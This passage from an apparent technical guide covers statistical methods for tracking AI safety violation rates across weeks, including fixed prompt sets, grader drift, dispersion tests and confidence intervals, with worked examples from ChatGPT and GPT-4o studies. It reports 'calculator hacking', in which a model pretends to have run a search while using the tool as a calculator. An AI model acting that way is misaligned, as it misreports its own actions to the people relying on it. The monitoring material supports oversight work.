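Fixed prompts also let a developer see which answers changed. If the two questions that GPT-3.5 answered in March were among the eight it answered in June, then six answers changed, all in the same direction. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split that lopsided would have about a 3% chance. If there was no overlap, ten answers changed, eight of them in the same direction, and the chance of a split at least that lopsided is about 11%. Both cases have the same totals, but the first is stronger evidence of a real change.

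Some of a model's answers change between runs even without an update, so comparing answers from two dates requires a baseline. On a survey of opinion questions, Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

The main weakness of a fixed set of prompts is that it becomes outdated. When a new method for evading safeguards appears, the set contains no examples of it, and a developer who trains against the prompts may fix those cases without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

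Teams often build test sets from prompts that produced violations in the past, and this selection can bias comparisons over time. Zahran and colleagues re-ran 786 prompts that had got harmful replies from Llama-3.2-3B with one particular date in the template. With the same date, all 786 got harmful replies again. With eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, only 68% to 85% did. A developer who re-ran such a set on a new date could see the violation rate fall by 15 to 32 percentage points even though the model had not changed.

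Some prompts in such a set succeeded only narrowly, so almost any small change to the input makes a few of them fail and the model appear to improve. Using the second run as the baseline, instead of the run that selected the prompts, removes much of this apparent improvement. Zahran and colleagues also recommend fixing the date and recording it with the results. A fixed date makes weeks comparable, but users receive the current date, so a team that cares about the difference should run the set with each.

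### Error bars for a fixed prompt set

Fixed prompts need a different error bar from live traffic. Suppose a team runs the same 100 prompts once a week, and the model should refuse all of them. It always refuses 80, never refuses 10, and refuses the remaining 10 half the time. If every failure to refuse counts as a violation, the expected violation rate is 15%.

The binomial formula gives a variance of 0.15 × 0.85/100, or a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. But only the 10 uncertain prompts can give different results from week to week, so the true variance is 10 × 0.25/100², about a fifth of the binomial figure, and the standard error is 1.6 points.

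This is the same variance formula as for fixed weeks, with prompts in place of weeks. V was negligible for the weekly data, but here the rates range from 0% to 100%, and subtracting V removes four-fifths of the binomial variance.

The binomial band can therefore hide real drift. Around 15%, it runs from about 8% to 22%. If an update made the model comply with five of the prompts it used to refuse, the expected rate would rise to 20%, which is well inside the band but more than three true standard errors from 15%. Comparing many weeks has the same problem. Even if the underlying rate drifted with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the weekly results would vary only as much as the binomial formula predicts for a model that never changes.

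To get the right error bar, the team can run each of its K prompts m times per window. If prompt i produces a violation in a share p̂ᵢ of its runs, the estimated variance of the overall rate is

Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/[K²(m − 1)]

If repeated runs of one prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, five runs per prompt would reduce the standard error in the example from 1.6 to 0.7 points.

Running the same prompts more times does not reduce the error from the choice of prompts. If the team drew its 100 prompts at random from a larger population, that error is √(V/100), or 3.2 points. It is the same in every window, so the team cannot detect it by comparing windows or reduce it by averaging them. After eight weeks of single runs, the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.6 points for these 100 prompts but just over 3.2 points for the larger population. The binomial formula for 800 trials gives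 1.3 points, so its intervals are too wide for detecting changes from week to week and too narrow for estimating the model's average rate on prompts of this kind. If the team wrote the prompts by hand, they are not a random sample, and the rate applies only to them.

### Choosing the length of a window

A window has to be long enough to contain a useful number of violations and short enough for the rate to stay roughly constant within it. A typical weekly sample in the running data, split evenly over seven days, gives about four violations a day, and chance alone could easily have made a daily count of four come out as two or seven. Rare categories, such as extremism in GPT-5.4's replies, need much longer windows or much larger samples.

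If usage follows a weekly cycle, each window should cover whole weeks. A ten-day window can have two, three or four weekend days, and its rate could vary with how many it contains. The next section describes research that looked for cycles in the behaviour of GPT-4o itself.

Cutting the data into more windows does not add information. If the rate in the running data shifts from week to week but stays constant within each week, the seven days of a week share the same rate and are not independent windows. A developer who treated all 56 days as independent, and kept the same τ², would calculate a standard error of 0.046 percentage points for the long-run rate, whereas the correct figure for eight weeks is 0.077.

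Known releases are natural places to start a new window. Anthropic's length limit for replies was in place from Thursday 16 April to Monday 20 April 2026, so a Monday-to-Sunday window would have combined three normal days with four affected ones. If the limit had doubled a violation rate of 0.60%, the average for that week would have been 0.94%, and the next week's average would have been close to normal.

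The developer should take these cuts from the release log before looking at the counts, because drawing the boundaries around a visible peak makes it look more significant than it is. Cutting at releases can leave windows with an unusual mix of weekdays, such as Thursday to Sunday here. Those windows should be compared with the same weekdays in earlier weeks.

### Separating grader drift from model drift

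A new version of a grader model can apply the same written rule quite differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had adjacent versions of several open models score the same research proposals. When the grader changed from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others, and the new version gave the same score to 93% of all proposals. These were quality scores rather than violation labels, but the result shows why a developer should compare the old and new graders' labels item by item. A new grader could flag as many conversations as the old one but flag different ones.

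The remedy is to keep a fixed sample of stored replies and have the current grader label it again in each window. Since the replies don't change, any systematic change in their labels comes from the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses stored replies to simulate two kinds of grader drift, one in which a smaller model takes over the scoring and one in which the same model scores under a harsher prompt.

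In the running data, violations rose from 35 in week 4 to 52 in week 5. Suppose the developer stored all 5,000 week 4 conversations and runs the week 5 grader on them. If it flags 50, the change in grader explains most of the rise. If it flags 36, the rise came from the replies, because either the model or the traffic changed. Language models can label the same conversation differently on repeated runs, so the developer should also run the old grader twice to see how much the count varies by chance.

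A fixed prompt set can then help to separate the model from the traffic.

| Material graded in each window | What can change the rate |
|---|---|
| New sample of live traffic | Model, settings, traffic or grader |
| New replies to fixed prompts | Model, settings or grader |
| Stored replies | Grader |

If the live rate rises while the other two hold steady, the most likely explanation is a change in traffic, provided the fixed prompts cover the behaviour in question.

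Using one fixed version of the grader prevents most of this trouble while that version remains available. A grader accessed through another company's API can change without notice, like the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. If the grader has to change, both versions should label the same conversations for at least one window so that the developer can estimate the size of the break in the series. Human graders can drift too, and the developer can check for this by mixing old conversations, unmarked, into their new work.

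### Correcting for grader error

A grader that never changes can still be wrong. Let s be the share of true violations that it catches, f the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags, and p the true violation rate. The rate it reports is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable conversations. A reported rate of 0.60% then corresponds to a true rate of about 0.45%. When violations are rare, a small change in the share of acceptable conversations wrongly flagged affects the reported rate far more than a large change in the share of violations caught. With the true rate unchanged, the reported rate would rise to 0.80% if the grader wrongly flagged 0.4% of acceptable conversations, but would fall only to 0.56% if it caught 80% of violations.

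Measuring f precisely enough is difficult. Two wrong flags among 1,000 conversations that people judged acceptable give an estimate of 0.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.05% to 0.73%. The upper end is higher than the reported rate, so on this evidence the true rate could be close to zero.

Having people check the flagged conversations directly is more efficient. The running data contain only 240 of them, and if reviewers confirm 160, confirmed violations make up 0.40% of the whole sample. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged conversations for violations the grader missed. If they find one in 2,000, the estimate rises to about 0.45%. This second check is now the main source of uncertainty, because one case in 2,000 is compatible with a missed-violation rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.28% among unflagged conversations. Reviewers can narrow that range by checking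 more of the conversations the grader found borderline and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

Running the grader repeatedly is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge, ten times per item, whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. A model that misjudged an item once tended to misjudge it again. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

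Statistical models can estimate a grader's error rates from repeated judgments alone, but only if they include this correlation. In the same study, a model that left it out produced 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers that missed the true value in all 42 settings. Including it raised coverage to 90% on the balanced items. Zhang and Martinez note that methods built on a random sample of human labels need fewer assumptions to estimate only an overall rate.

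Whichever method the developer uses, a single correction for the whole period removes a constant bias but leaves grader drift in the data. If people review each week's flagged conversations (between 18 and 52 in the running data), they can detect changes in how many flags are wrong. To detect changes in missed violations, they also need to check unflagged conversations regularly.

### More weeks or more labels

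In the running data, grading ten times as many conversations in each of the eight weeks would take 400,000 labels and reduce the standard error of the long-run rate by about 12%. Doubling the number of weeks would take 80,000 labels and reduce the standard error by about 29%.

How many conversations are worth grading each week depends on the ratio μ(1 − μ)/τ². When the weekly sample is about as large as this ratio, sampling error within the week is as large as the variation between weeks. In the running data, that happens at about 1,700 conversations. Grading 1,700 a week instead of 5,000 would cut the work by two-thirds and raise the standard error only from 0.077 to 0.094 percentage points. But the ratio depends heavily on τ, which is only roughly estimated. It is about 6,000 if τ is 0.1 percentage points and about 370 if τ is 0.4.

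In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this kind of planning on benchmarks whose problems share sources. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, generates many versions of a maths problem from a single template. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from 10 templates, and 2.7 points when they came from 100. With 20 templates, increasing the number of problems per template from 5 to 10 reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

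Pilot data predicted these differences well when the pilot was large enough. Qiu used 15 source questions to predict that concentrating the problems on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure on other questions was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 splits of the data, and single predictions could be off by up to 16%. With only six pilot questions, errors ranged from −38% to +20%.

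Qiu recommends pilot data from at least 15 sources, which for a safety rate would mean about 15 weeks. This number is only a rough guide, because templates explain about three-quarters of the variance in GSM-Symbolic results, while weeks explain less than a thousandth of the variance between conversations in the running data. Weekly rates from an earlier model can also serve as pilot data, but Qiu warns that results from one model may not suit another.

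Qiu's formula also covers targets between the measured-period average and the long-run rate. It multiplies the between-source part of the variance by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources sampled and T is the number available. Suppose a developer wants the average for a 13-week quarter but grades conversations from only eight weeks, picked at random. The between-week part of the variance is then 5/13 of what it would be for the long-run rate, and the standard error is 0.056 percentage points.

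A developer that has stored past conversations can get more weeks of data without waiting. It can spread the 40,000 labels over the last 32 weeks, as in the earlier table of designs, and grade all the sampled conversations with the same version of the grader, which avoids drift between grader versions. Privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep the conversations, and the older weeks help only if the same model and similar settings were in use.

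Labels matter more for the average over the measured period and for a current rate estimated from the latest week alone. A team deciding whether to reverse a new system prompt should therefore use its grading budget on conversations from after the change.

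## Testing whether windows differ by more than chance

The dispersion test compares the variation between windows with the amount that binomial sampling alone would produce. If the observed variation is much larger, the windows probably do not share one rate.

### The dispersion test

Let xₜ be the number of violations in window t, nₜ the number of conversations graded and p̂ the pooled rate. The test statistic, due to Karl Pearson, is

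X² = Σ (xₜ − nₜp̂)² / [nₜp̂(1 − p̂)]

Each term is the squared gap between a window's actual and expected count, divided by the binomial variance of that count. If all T windows share one rate, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of T − 1. One degree of freedom is lost because p̂ comes from the same data. The dispersion ratio is

φ = X²/(T − 1)

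so φ should be close to 1 when the windows differ only by chance.

In the running data, the expected count is 30 a week, with a binomial variance of 5,000 × 0.006 × 0.994 = 29.82. The squared gaps for the eight weeks are 100, 16, 144, 25, 484, 1, 36 and 16, which add up to 822. So X² = 822/29.82 = 27.6, and φ = 27.6/7 = 3.9. If the eight weeks shared one rate, an X² at least this large would occur in about one in 3,800 data sets (p = 0.0003).

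That is strong evidence that the rate moved, but how far it moved is much less certain. Eight windows give only a rough estimate of φ, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 16.

Week 5 contributes 16.2 of the total X² of 27.6. If 240 violations fell at random across eight equal weeks, a given week would have a 0.00005 chance of getting 52 or more, and the chance that at least one of the eight would is about 0.0004. Week 5 is therefore surprising even for the highest of eight weeks. Without week 5, X² falls to 10.1 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.12), so most of the evidence for drift comes from that week.

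The test ignores the order of the weeks, so shuffling them would give the same X². A trend test is better for detecting a steady rise because it concentrates the evidence in one degree of freedom. In the running data, a straight-line trend accounts for 4.1 of the total X² of 27.6. That gives p = 0.04 if the variance is binomial, but the weeks scatter around the line with about four times the binomial variance, which often produces a slope this steep by chance.

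The formula suits random samples of live traffic. For a fixed set of prompts, the denominator should be the variance estimated from repeated runs of each prompt, which is smaller.

### How φ depends on the number of violations

With n graded conversations in each window, the expected value of φ is the same factor by which the binomial variance falls short for the long-run rate:

1 + (n − 1)τ²/(μ(1 − μ))

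Park (2017), in *Testing homogeneity of proportions from sparse binomial data*, gives a formula for the expected value of X² when the rates are fixed but unequal, and it leads to the same expression. When violations are rare, 1 − μ is close to 1, and for a large sample n − 1 is close to n. The expression then simplifies to

φ ≈ 1 + nμ × (τ/μ)²

Here nμ is the expected number of violations per window, and τ/μ is the relative drift, the standard deviation of the weekly rates divided by their mean. In the running data nμ is 30 and τ/μ is about 0.31, so φ is about 1 + 30 × 0.097, or 3.9.

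The same φ can therefore describe very different amounts of drift. GPT-5.4's sample contained about 350,000 conversations a week, which would yield about 1,130 cases at a rate of 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns. At that count, a relative drift of only 5% would produce a φ of 3.8. The test would probably reject a common rate within a few more weeks, even though the model's rate would be nearly constant for most practical purposes.

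Statisticians who compare hospitals often find similar values. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* reports an overdispersion parameter φ of 4.39 for audit data from 41 hospitals. Several hospitals stood out before the correction for overdispersion, but only two did afterwards, one worse than expected and one better. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, had warned that ignoring such variation could lead analysts to classify many institutions as abnormal. Because φ grows with the number of cases per unit, a φ of about 4 in both settings does not mean that hospitals differ from one another as much as the weeks in the running data do. To compare the amount of drift, analysts have to convert φ back into τ/μ.

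### Why a quiet test on rare harms proves little

The dependence on nμ matters most for rare violations. In the table, the relative drift stays at 0.31 and only the expected number of violations changes. The last column is the approximate chance that a test at the 5% level detects the drift in eight weeks.

| Expected violations per week | Expected φ | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 9% |
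| 5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 30 | 3.9 | 83% |
| 100 | 10.7 | 99% |

At 1.5 violations a week, the test detects the drift only 9% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. A developer would need more than 600 weeks of data, or about twelve years, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Failing to detect drift is therefore weak evidence that a rare harm has a stable rate. Suppose φ is 1 over eight weeks. With 30 violations a week, the developer could conclude that the relative drift, meaning the standard deviation of the weekly rates divided by their mean, is probably below about 0.27. With 1.5 violations a week, the same φ is compatible with a relative drift above 1.

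This mistake has affected medical research. Park describes a meta-analysis by Nissen and Wolski of the cardiovascular safety of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. Deaths were so rare that more than 80% of the studies had none in the control group. The chi-squared test did not reject a common effect, so Nissen and Wolski combined the studies with a method that assumes a common effect. Two large studies dominated the combined result, and a method that allowed for differences between studies gave conflicting results. According to Park, researchers now agree that the method allowing for differences was the better choice.

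Merging weeks into longer windows does not solve the problem if the weekly rates are independent. A four-week window contains four times as many violations, but averaging four weekly rates divides their relative variance by four, so the expected φ stays the same and there are fewer windows to compare. In the running data, merging the weeks into four fortnights gives counts of 46, 53, 83 and 58. Their φ is 4.3, close to the weekly value, but the p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.005. Longer windows do help when the rate changes slowly, because adjacent weeks have similar rates and averaging them removes little of the drift.

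Grading more conversations raises nμ, but going from 1.5 expected violations a week to 30 would mean grading 100,000 conversations a week instead of 5,000. Testing many rare categories together takes less grading. If a team tracks twenty independent categories with 1.5 expected violations each, it can add up their X² values and their degrees of freedom. The chance of detecting the same relative drift then rises from 9% to about a third. A significant result indicates that some of the rates are moving, but not which ones.

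### Simulated and exact tests for small counts

The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and a team can avoid it by simulation. Keep the size of each window and the total number of violations as they are, shuffle the labels at random across all the graded conversations, and recalculate X². After B shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with X² at least as large as the observed one)/(B + 1)

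The standard chi-squared test in the statistical language R offers this simulation as an option. Dalgaard (2002) explains in *Monte Carlo chisq test* that the simulation holds the totals fixed, so with enough shuffles it should behave much like Fisher's exact test for small samples. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 2,000 shuffles the minimum is about 0.0005, which is larger than the 0.0003 for the running data. *Two-sided table test with fixed margins*, a function in the R package MESS, runs 100,000 shuffles by default. About 26 of them should reach the observed X² if the chi-squared approximation is accurate here.

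For very small counts, one can calculate the p-value exactly. Suppose a rare category produces 0, 1, 2, 0, 5, 1, 1 and 2 violations in eight weeks with equal samples. The mean is 1.5 and X² is 12.0, for which the chi-squared distribution gives p = 0.10. The exact calculation, which counts every way 12 violations could fall into eight weeks, gives p = 0.115. Week 5 has more than three times the average rate, but the test cannot rule out chance.

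The approximation works well in that example because the weeks are the same size. Park shows that sparse data can make X² more variable than the chi-squared distribution implies. With many groups and one expected event in each, the variance formula gives 1.5 times the usual variance, so a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 9%.

That formula measures each group's deviation from a known rate. Estimating the rate from the data makes a difference when the windows are of equal size, although Park argues that it makes none in large samples. Once the total number of violations N is fixed, the variance of X² is almost exactly 2(T − 1)(1 − 1/N), slightly less than the chi-squared value of 2(T − 1).

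The extra variance returns when the windows are very unequal. Suppose a developer finds 12 violations in seven full weeks of 5,000 conversations and one short window of 250. The short window should contain 0.085 violations on average. If it contains even one, which happens about 8% of the time, it adds almost 10 to X². The 5% threshold is 14.1, so a typical contribution from the remaining weeks is enough for the test to reject. Cutting windows at release dates, as the previous section recommended, can create short windows like this. The developer should then use the simulated p-value.

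### Weekly rates in OpenAI's deployments

Williams and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence of how much safety rates change in production. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four successive ChatGPT models. They plotted weekly rates with binomial error bars for three of the models, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data did not span a comparable part of its deployment. They also dropped weeks with less than half the median weekly sample, which avoids very short windows.

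Williams and colleagues compared two rates by dividing the larger by the smaller. The median variation within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. Taken at face value, these results suggest that in a typical category, a user would notice the replacement of a model less than the ordinary variation during its deployment. They infer that forecasts for a new model might improve by relying on the most recent traffic.

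However, the ratios between weeks include sampling error. The study does not report its size, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. GPT-5's sample of roughly 200,000 conversations covered about 14 weeks, or about 14,000 conversations a week. A category with a rate of 10 violations per 100,000 conversations would produce about 1.4 violations a week, close to the first row of the table above.

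With counts this low, large ratios are common even if the rate never changes. Williams and colleagues add half a violation to each count before taking ratios, to avoid dividing by zero. With that adjustment, two weeks with the same underlying rate would differ by a median factor of 1.8. They would differ by a factor of at least 1.5 about two-thirds of the time and at least 3 about 40% of the time. Across the nine content categories and three model changes in the study's tables, the median change from one model to the next was only a factor of 1.5. For rare categories, sampling error alone could therefore make the variation within a deployment look larger than the effect of a new model.

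This calculation depends on the stated sample size, which may be too low for some of the GPT-5 figures. The study gives GPT-5's extremism rate as 0.1 per 100,000, or 0.2 cases in 200,000 conversations. If the weekly rates came from a million conversations in total, a category at 10 per 100,000 would produce about 7 violations a week, and the median factor from chance alone would be about 1.4.

Common categories give much better evidence. GPT-5.2's sample averaged about 27,000 conversations a week, in which roughly 72 fabricated facts would be expected. If the underlying rate drifted as much as in the running data, the expected φ would be 8, and the test would probably detect the drift even in the roughly seven weeks available. With the same drift, the expected φ for self-harm content would be only 1.13, because only 1.3 cases are expected a week. Publishing the weekly counts would let outsiders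 calculate X² for each category and separate drift from sampling error.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasting method is unlikely to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Testing for drift requires behaviours that are far more common. With 14,000 conversations a week, a behaviour would have to occur in about 1 in 480 replies, over 400 times that limit, to produce 30 cases a week.

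Even if the rates did move, the study cannot show that the models themselves changed. Williams and colleagues note that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison. The variation within GPT-5's deployment may include the effects of several deliberate changes by OpenAI, some of which may have been similar to a release.

The reversal above the 75th percentile is consistent with most releases changing most categories slightly and a few categories a lot. For example, calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. But some of the extreme ratios between models are also based on very few violations. The largest tabulated change in a content category, a 17.9-fold rise in extremism from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, brought the rate to only 2.0 per 100,000, or about four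 cases in 200,000 conversations.

### A reported daily and weekly cycle in GPT-4o

Drift can also follow a regular cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for one by asking a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours. They collected 6,930 answers from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question had four options, and each correct decision to select or reject an option earned a quarter of a point. Scores averaged 0.632 with a standard deviation of 0.260, and had no significant upward or downward trend.

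Tschisgale and Wulff suspected that heavy demand might lead a provider to run a model in cheaper, less accurate ways, which would produce daily and weekly cycles in its performance. They averaged the ten scores at each time point and applied Fourier analysis, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths and measures the strength of each. Six cycles exceeded their significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the averaged scores to these cycles and conclude that the model's performance varies substantially over time.

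The following calculations are not in the study but use only its published figures. The first applies the idea behind the dispersion test. The powers of the six cycles add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the variance of the averaged scores, the total variance is 0.00139/0.203, or 0.00686. If nothing changed over time, averages of ten independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.260 would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.00676. The ratio of the two variances, which corresponds to φ, is 1.01. With about 700 time points, chance would move this ratio by about 0.05 in either direction, so there is no detectable excess variation.

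If the six cycles reflected true changes in performance, they would add to the sampling variance, and the variance of the averages would be about 0.0080. The researchers filled nine missing time points with the overall mean, which lowered the observed variance by about 1.3%. Even after correcting for this, the observed variance is 0.0069 or 0.0070, depending on rounding, which is about 2.5 standard errors below 0.0080.

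The number of significant cycles is also consistent with chance. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and set a separate 5% threshold for each frequency. They divided the series into overlapping segments of 175 time points, which gives about 88 frequencies. With that many tests, noise alone should produce about four false peaks, and if the tests were independent, it would produce six or more over a quarter of the time. The method also spreads power between neighbouring frequencies, so false peaks tend to come in adjacent pairs, and the peaks at 7.3 and 5.5 days are adjacent.

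Selecting only the peaks that pass the 5% threshold also explains the 20% figure. In pure noise, this method assigns each frequency an average of 3/175, or 1.7%, of the variance. These shares add up to about 150% because neighbouring frequencies overlap. The threshold is about 1.8 times the average, or 3.0% of the variance, so any six frequencies that pass it will together appear to explain at least 18%. The strongest reported peak, at 21.0 hours, has 2.3 times the average power, and noise would produce a peak at least that strong somewhere in the spectrum about half the time.

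The evidence for a real cycle is the location of the peaks. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce peaks near 7 days, 28 hours, 24 hours and 21 hours. The observed peaks at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours match two of these. If the researchers had tested only those four periods, at least two would have appeared significant by chance about 1.4% of the time.

But the same theory allows many other combinations of daily and weekly rhythms, which together cover every whole number of cycles per week, so any peak will be fairly close to a predicted frequency. The peaks at 30.9, 9.6 and 8.6 hours lie nearly midway between neighbouring predictions. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute such mismatches to the limited resolution of their method.

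GPT-4o's performance may still have changed over time. The variance of the averages is compatible with true changes with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, which could include a weak weekly cycle. The study used one question and one model, so it cannot rule out cycles in other tasks, other models or safety rates. The data and code are public, so a more direct test is possible. It would compare the spread of the average scores across the 693 recorded time points with the spread of the ten scores within each, and then test only the weekly and daily frequencies.

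## Computing an interval for the long-run rate

The eight weeks in the running data almost certainly had different underlying rates, so the binomial interval of 0.53% to 0.68% is too narrow for the long-run rate. Several methods give a wider interval. They differ in how they estimate the variation between weeks and in whether they account for how rough that estimate is with only eight weeks of data. In their basic form, all treat the weekly rates as independent draws from one stable process.

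### A t-interval on the weekly rates

The simplest method treats each week's observed rate as a single observation. If s is the standard deviation of the T observed rates, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± t · s/√T

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight weeks t is 2.36, which exceeds the usual 1.96 because s is itself an estimate from only eight numbers.

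In the running example, s is 0.217 percentage points, so the standard error is 0.217/√8, or 0.077 points. The interval is 0.60% ± 0.18 points, or 0.42% to 0.78%, which is more than twice as wide as the binomial interval.

The method doesn't need to separate drift from sampling error, because both affect the spread of the observed rates. It also allows for dependence within a week, because s includes the extra error that arises when one user supplies many of the week's conversations or a grader is too strict all week. The weeks must be independent of each other, and the average of the weekly rates must be roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when most weeks have only a few violations.

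Equal weights suit samples of similar size. Cochran (1943), in *Analysis of variance for percentages based on unequal numbers*, advised first considering whether equal weights are adequate, and estimating the binomial variation and the extra variation separately only if they are not.

### Inflating the binomial variance

A second method keeps the binomial formula and multiplies its variance by the dispersion ratio φ:

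standard error = √(φ · p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

In the running data, φ is 3.94, which raises the binomial standard error from 0.039 to 0.077 points, the same as for the t-interval. The two standard errors always agree when the windows are of equal size, because φ is then the variance of the average weekly rate, s²/T, divided by the binomial variance. Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial on surveys that estimate prevalence at several sites, computes it this way and gets 5.56 for its example data.

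Dividing the sample size by φ has the same effect as multiplying the variance by φ. The 40,000 graded conversations become an effective sample of about 10,200, and the 240 violations become 61. Rao and Scott proposed this method for clustered yes-or-no data in 1992. It does not assume a specific model of the correlation within clusters, and an analyst can then enter the adjusted counts into any standard program for independent data.

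The effective counts can go into any of the binomial formulas. Wilson gives 0.47% to 0.77%, and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.46% to 0.77%. Unlike the t-interval, these intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, as they should for a low rate, and they cannot go below zero. Saha, Miller and Wang (2015) derive a Wilson interval for clustered data that amounts to the same calculation. In their paper, *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, it was among the best of the 15 methods compared.

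Both ranges are narrower than the t-interval because they use 1.96 and so treat φ as known. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, modified the binomial interval for surveys with few positive cases. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, gives the version that US health statisticians use. It shrinks the effective sample size once more, by the squared ratio of two t percentiles:

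n* = [p̂(1 − p̂)/variance of p̂] × (t with N − 1 degrees of freedom / t with T − 1 degrees of freedom)²

With eight weeks of data, the last factor is (1.96/2.36)², or 0.69. The effective sample falls to about 7,000 conversations with 42 violations, and the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an interval of 0.43% to 0.81%.

How well the adjustment works depends on the sample design. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes a 1999 gambling survey in New Zealand with rates of 0.5% and 1.3%, similar to many safety rates. The statisticians were interested in Korn and Graubard's method but worried that it had been tested in simulations of a very different type of survey. The same concern applies to weekly safety data, because the simulated clusters had 10 or 100 people, whereas a week here has 5,000 conversations.

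Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, attribute most of the remaining undercoverage in such intervals to error in the estimated effective sample size. They had more success with better variance estimates than with Korn–Graubard-type adjustments. Their variance estimates assume the same within-cluster correlation for all parts of the survey, which may introduce some bias but makes the estimates much steadier. A developer with separate samples from a phone app and a website could likewise estimate one correlation from both samples.

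### Adding a between-week variance

Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine studies with different true effects, estimates τ² explicitly. Applied to weeks, it gives each observed rate a variance of τ² + vₜ, where vₜ is the sampling variance p(1 − p)/nₜ. When the weeks are of equal size, subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance gives a simple moment estimate:

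τ̂² = s² − p̂(1 − p̂)/n

In the running data this is 4.70 × 10⁻⁶ − 1.19 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, the value used earlier, so τ is about 0.19 percentage points. Abel and Elliott (2019), in *Identifying and quantifying variation between healthcare organisations and geographical regions*, warn that analysts often fail to account for chance and so overestimate how much hospitals or regions truly differ.

When the samples differ in size, the usual moment estimate is the DerSimonian–Laird estimator. Let wₜ = 1/vₜ, let p̂_w be the average of the weekly rates with these weights, and let Q = Σ wₜ(p̂ₜ − p̂_w)². Then

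τ̂² = [Q − (T − 1)] / [Σwₜ − Σwₜ²/Σwₜ]

with negative values set to zero. The main alternative, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), assumes that the weekly rates are normally distributed. It picks the τ² that makes the observed differences between weeks most probable, after allowing for the estimation of their mean. If the pooled rate supplies the sampling variance for every week, both estimators give 0.19 points here, exactly as the simple subtraction does. If each week's own rate supplies it, DerSimonian–Laird gives 0.16 and REML gives 0.17.

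τ can also be estimated from the within-cluster correlation, which here is τ²/(μ(1 − μ)). John and colleagues mention more than 25 estimators of that correlation. Three of those they describe give 0.00059, 0.00049 and 0.00049 in the running data, or τ of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.17 points. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty from having only eight weeks of data, which leaves τ anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.43 points.

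The estimate of the long-run rate is a weighted average of the weekly rates with weights 1/(τ̂² + vₜ), and its variance is one divided by the sum of the weights. With pooled sampling variances the weights are equal, the estimate is 0.60%, and a normal quantile of 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 0.45% to 0.75%.

This interval again treats τ as known. The Hartung–Knapp correction multiplies the variance by

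q = Σ (p̂ₜ − μ̂)²/(τ̂² + vₜ) / (T − 1)

where μ̂ is the weighted average, and replaces 1.96 with the t percentile. If the estimate of τ² is too low, the weekly rates scatter more than the model expects, so q rises above 1 and widens the interval. With equal weights τ̂² cancels out and the result is the t-interval, 0.42% to 0.78%. Equal windows therefore give the analyst no reason to prefer the more complicated calculation.

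### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

The methods above treat the weekly rates as approximately normal. A hierarchical model instead uses the exact binomial probability of each week's count and adds a distribution for the underlying rates. In the beta-binomial model, each week's rate comes from a beta distribution with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between labels from the same week. Averaging the binomial probability over that distribution gives the probability of each possible count, including zero.

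The maximum-likelihood estimates for the running data are μ = 0.60% and ρ = 0.00044, which together correspond to a τ of 0.16 points. The profile-likelihood interval contains every value of μ whose log-likelihood, maximised over ρ, is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. This interval runs from 0.47% to 0.78%.

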